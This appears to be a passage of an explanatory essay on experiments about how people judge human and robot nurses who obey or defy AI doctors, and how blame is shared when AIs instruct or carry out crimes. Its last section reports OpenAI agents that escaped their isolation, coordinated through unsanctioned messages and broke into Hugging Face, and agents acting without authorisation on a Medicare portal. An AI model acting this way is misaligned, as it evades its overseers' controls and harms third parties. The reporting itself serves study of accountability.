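| Human or robot nurse | 2.46 |
| Human or AI doctor | 1.11 |
| Interaction of nurse and decision | 30.95 |
| Interaction of doctor and decision | 4.38 |
| Interaction of nurse and doctor | 0.68 |
| Interaction of all three | 0.06 |

The nurse's decision had by far the largest effect on the ratings, with people preferring nurses who disobeyed. Participants again rated the robot lower than the human for obeying. Replacing the human doctor with an AI did not significantly change the ratings overall. It also did not increase disapproval of the robot, even though there is no human between the order and the patient when a robot obeys an AI.

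Whether the doctor was a human or an AI mattered only in combination with the decision to obey or disobey. Participants approved of disobedience somewhat more when the order came from the AI. The paper reports p = .03 for this result, though an F of 4.38 corresponds more closely to .037. The effect is small, accounting for about 1% of the variation left after the other factors, compared with 17% for the decision itself and 6% for the interaction of nurse and decision.

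The chain-of-command explanation of the drone study holds that superiors' approval excuses a human more than a machine. The nurse stories fit this explanation, because people criticized a human who carried out the doctor's order less than a robot that did the same. If only a human's order provided this excuse, a human nurse who obeyed an AI should have lost much of her advantage over the robot. That loss would have appeared as an interaction of all three details, but the interaction was close to zero. An AI's order therefore seems to have excused the human nurse about as well as a doctor's did.

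However, that conclusion rests on finding no effect, and a comparison of two groups of 62 people could easily miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Participants may also have been kinder to the human nurse for reasons unrelated to the order, such as assuming that she felt bad about it.

### One nurse against three

Laakasuo and colleagues also found that participants approved more of the robot nurse that disobeyed the AI doctor than of the other three disobedient nurses taken together (F = 7.41, p = .006). They conclude that people approve of disobeying an AI doctor most when the nurse is also a robot.

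This describes the highest rating fairly, but the comparison cannot show that people respond in a special way to one machine defying another. Suppose that people give a few extra tenths of a point to any robot that disobeys, and a few to anyone who disobeys an AI. The robot that disobeys an AI gets both, so it scores above the average of the other three without any special effect. If the combination itself mattered, the advantage of being a robot should have changed when the doctor became an AI, but neither interaction that would reveal such a change was significant.

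The F values in the table suggest that simple addition is enough. Laakasuo and colleagues write that there was no significant difference between human and robot nurses who disobeyed. If the eight groups were about equal in size, we can check this by working backwards from the effect of the nurse (2.46) and its interaction with the decision (30.95). For nurses who obeyed, the difference between human and robot should be

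(√30.95 + √2.46)² / 2 ≈ 25.4

which agrees with the 25.34 that the paper reports. For nurses who disobeyed, it should be

(√30.95 − √2.46)² / 2 ≈ 8.0

An F of 8.0 would be significant (p ≈ .005), with the robot rated higher than the human. The paper's text and table are inconsistent here. If the table is right, much of the robot's lead in the comparison of one nurse with three came from a preference for disobedient robots, whichever doctor they disobeyed.

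The same arithmetic, applied to the table for Study 5, implies that participants clearly preferred a human nurse who disobeyed to one who obeyed (F of about 10.6). Their preference for disobedience was about three times as large for the robot. So people objected to forced medication by anyone, and objected more when a robot did it. This qualifies a common summary of these experiments. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes them as showing that we allow humans, but not machines, to make forced medication decisions, and the University of Helsinki likewise wrote that people accepted the human nurse's decision.

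### "In line with" and "the opposite of" the drone study

Laakasuo and colleagues describe their results both as "in line with" the drone study *AI in the Sky* and as "the opposite" of its findings. Both descriptions are defensible because they refer to different comparisons.

In both stories, participants judged a disobedient machine no more harshly than a disobedient human. In the drone story, they blamed the machine less than the pilot for cancelling the strike. In the nurse story, they rated the disobedient robot at least as highly as the disobedient human.

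The other comparison, between a human who obeys and one who disobeys, gave opposite results for the pilot and the nurse. Participants blamed the pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but they generally preferred a nurse who defied the doctor to one who obeyed, unless the defiant nurse was bad at her job.

The most likely reason is that most participants in the drone study agreed with the order. The nurse story, by contrast, gives readers reason to think the doctor is wrong, because the patient does not want the medicine and could recover without it.

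The studies also agree less closely than they seem to. The drone study found a difference between pilot and machine in blame but not in judgments of wrongness. The nurse studies measured moral approval, which might not have captured a difference in blame.

### Obedience or respect for the patient?

Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people prefer robots that can set aside an order for a moral principle. In their story, though, disobeying the doctor and respecting the patient are the same act. Several of the ten statements are about the patient, for example that the nurse was considerate of his mental well-being, and none is about obedience. If the doctor had ordered Lena to leave the patient alone and she had forced the medicine on him anyway, she would also have disobeyed, but probably few people would have approved.

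The paper acknowledges that people may simply favour humane treatment. If so, the doctor being an AI explains less of the result. Participants approved somewhat more of a nurse who disobeyed Walter, the AI doctor. They may have thought that Walter had less authority than a human doctor, or that Walter was more likely to be wrong about the patient. In the second case, they would have seen ignoring the advice as good medicine, which has little to do with rank. Nobody rated the doctor, human or AI, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also cannot show whether people blame a hospital more for putting an AI in charge.

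Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested a milder version of the story on 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal. A human or robot carer talked to a patient who refused medication, then either accepted the refusal or did not, but never used force. People again found it more acceptable to respect the patient's wishes, and they held the human more responsible than the robot. The abstract also reports a difference in warmth between human and robot, but none in acceptance, where the robot did worse in the nurse studies. Perhaps people object to a robot in particular only when it uses physical force.

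Participants in that experiment also thought the carer who overrode the patient was less warm but more competent and trustworthy. Whether people approve of a decision is therefore a poor guide to how much they would trust whoever made it. The sample is a weakness, since the researchers removed 317 of the 841 participants, most of them for leaving over half the questions blank.

The euthanasia experiments that Laakasuo and colleagues published in 2025 are consistent with this. The gap in approval between human and robot doctors disappeared when the patient was conscious and asked for help to die, even though ending that patient's life is more drastic than turning off a comatose patient's life support. In these experiments and in the nurse studies, people judged a machine most harshly when it acted against a patient's wishes or without knowing them. The gap also seemed to depend partly on whether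 the AI could explain its decision. Similarly, the care-home residents wanted a nurse they could question.

None of these follow-ups repeats Study 5's test of how people judge a nurse who disobeys an AI. Study 5's most distinctive result, the extra approval for disobeying Walter, therefore comes from a single experiment, and its F statistic was not far above the significance threshold.

### When an AI tells a person to commit a crime

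Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closer to the question of blame by asking people to judge both the one who gives an instruction and the one who carries it out. Their participants, from Britain and the United States, read about someone who lost money when a hacker broke into bank accounts. In one pair of stories, a human tells an AI to make money by hacking banks, or an AI tells a human to do so, and the other party complies. In another pair, the instruction is only to make money, and the one who receives it chooses to hack. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100:

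| | Blame of the one who instructed | Blame of the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells human to hack | 57 | 87 |
| Human tells AI to make money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells human to make money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction included the crime, people assigned the human 87 points of blame, whether the human gave the instruction or obeyed it. They also assigned the AI 57 points when it gave the instruction, but they did not blame the human any less for obeying it.

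Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to autonomy. An AI that carries out a human's instruction may seem to have had little choice, whereas a human given the same instruction by an AI can refuse. This is plausible, but unlike a chief physician, their AI had no authority over the human. The experiment gave the human no duty to obey and no job to lose by refusing, and most people know that hacking banks is a crime. A nurse who follows a hospital's AI has a better excuse, so these figures probably overstate how much blame she would get.

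Vague instructions also greatly reduced the human's blame. A human who asked an AI for money without mentioning a crime got 50 points of blame, 37 fewer than one who told it to hack. People who want a dishonest result could therefore avoid some blame by keeping their instructions vague. In experiments on cheating, people were more likely to get machines to cheat for them when they could set a general goal than when they had to spell out what to do. The machines in those experiments were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions.

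People seem less willing to follow instructions from an AI than from a human, whether the instructions are ethical or unethical. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people were less likely to follow ethical advice from an AI supervisor, partly because they worried less about how it would judge them. They complied more when the AI seemed more human. In four other experiments with 1,701 people, employees followed unethical instructions from a human supervisor more than those from an AI. An AI supervisor is therefore less able than a human one to prevent misconduct, but also less able to pressure people into it. People who obey an AI's unethical order may also have less of an excuse, because the order was easier to ignore, though these experiments measured what people did and not how others judged them.

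### When an AI directs another AI

Many AI agents consist of a language model that plans the work and tools that carry it out. Carro and Lagnado split their AI this way for a separate experiment with 160 people. A human gave an instruction, the language model turned it into concrete steps, and an "agentic tool" followed them and took the money.

When the human told the system to hack banks, participants gave the human 93 points of blame, the language model 48 and the tool 50. When the human only asked for money, the human got 28, the language model 70 and the tool 79. In the second story, participants blamed the tool slightly but significantly more than the model, which was its superior and had directed it step by step. Earlier research with human characters similarly found that people tend to see whoever is closest to the harm as its main cause.

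More importantly, a human who had asked for money got 50 points of blame when a single AI chose the crime, but 28 when the experimenters described the same AI as two parts. If that holds up, a company or a user could look less guilty for the same actions because a story about the harm mentions more pieces of software. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups of participants for different experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop. Describing the AI as two parts also did not protect a human who had asked for the crime outright.

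In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. In one version the company had ignored the results of its security tests, and in the other it had never run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the loss in both versions. Including it lowered their ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human actor affects only how people judge the other humans. Their experiment with the divided AI complicates this conclusion, because adding a machine also lowered the human's ratings.

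The two experiments show that people will distribute blame across a chain of machines, and that the human's share depends on what the human asked for and how many other actors the story includes. Neither experiment resembles a military or hospital hierarchy, and none of the machines refused anything.

### Who answered for OpenAI's agents

Real organisations have begun to face a related problem. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had coordinated through unsanctioned messages.

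Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably behind it. OpenAI then had to explain what had happened, and in August it published a technical report alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research. It also paused part of its training for two weeks. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

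OpenAI's agents also acted without authorisation in a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There, too, a government could question the company that the agents belonged to.

These cases are not evidence about whom ordinary people blame, because an investigator has to choose someone who can produce records, answer questions and change what happens next. That rules out the agents, whatever the public thinks of them. The Hugging Face attack also involved fewer parties who could be held responsible than the bank story does, because OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, and no outside user shared the responsibility. If a customer's agent had given the instructions to agents from two other companies, investigators would first have had to work out whose records to ask for.
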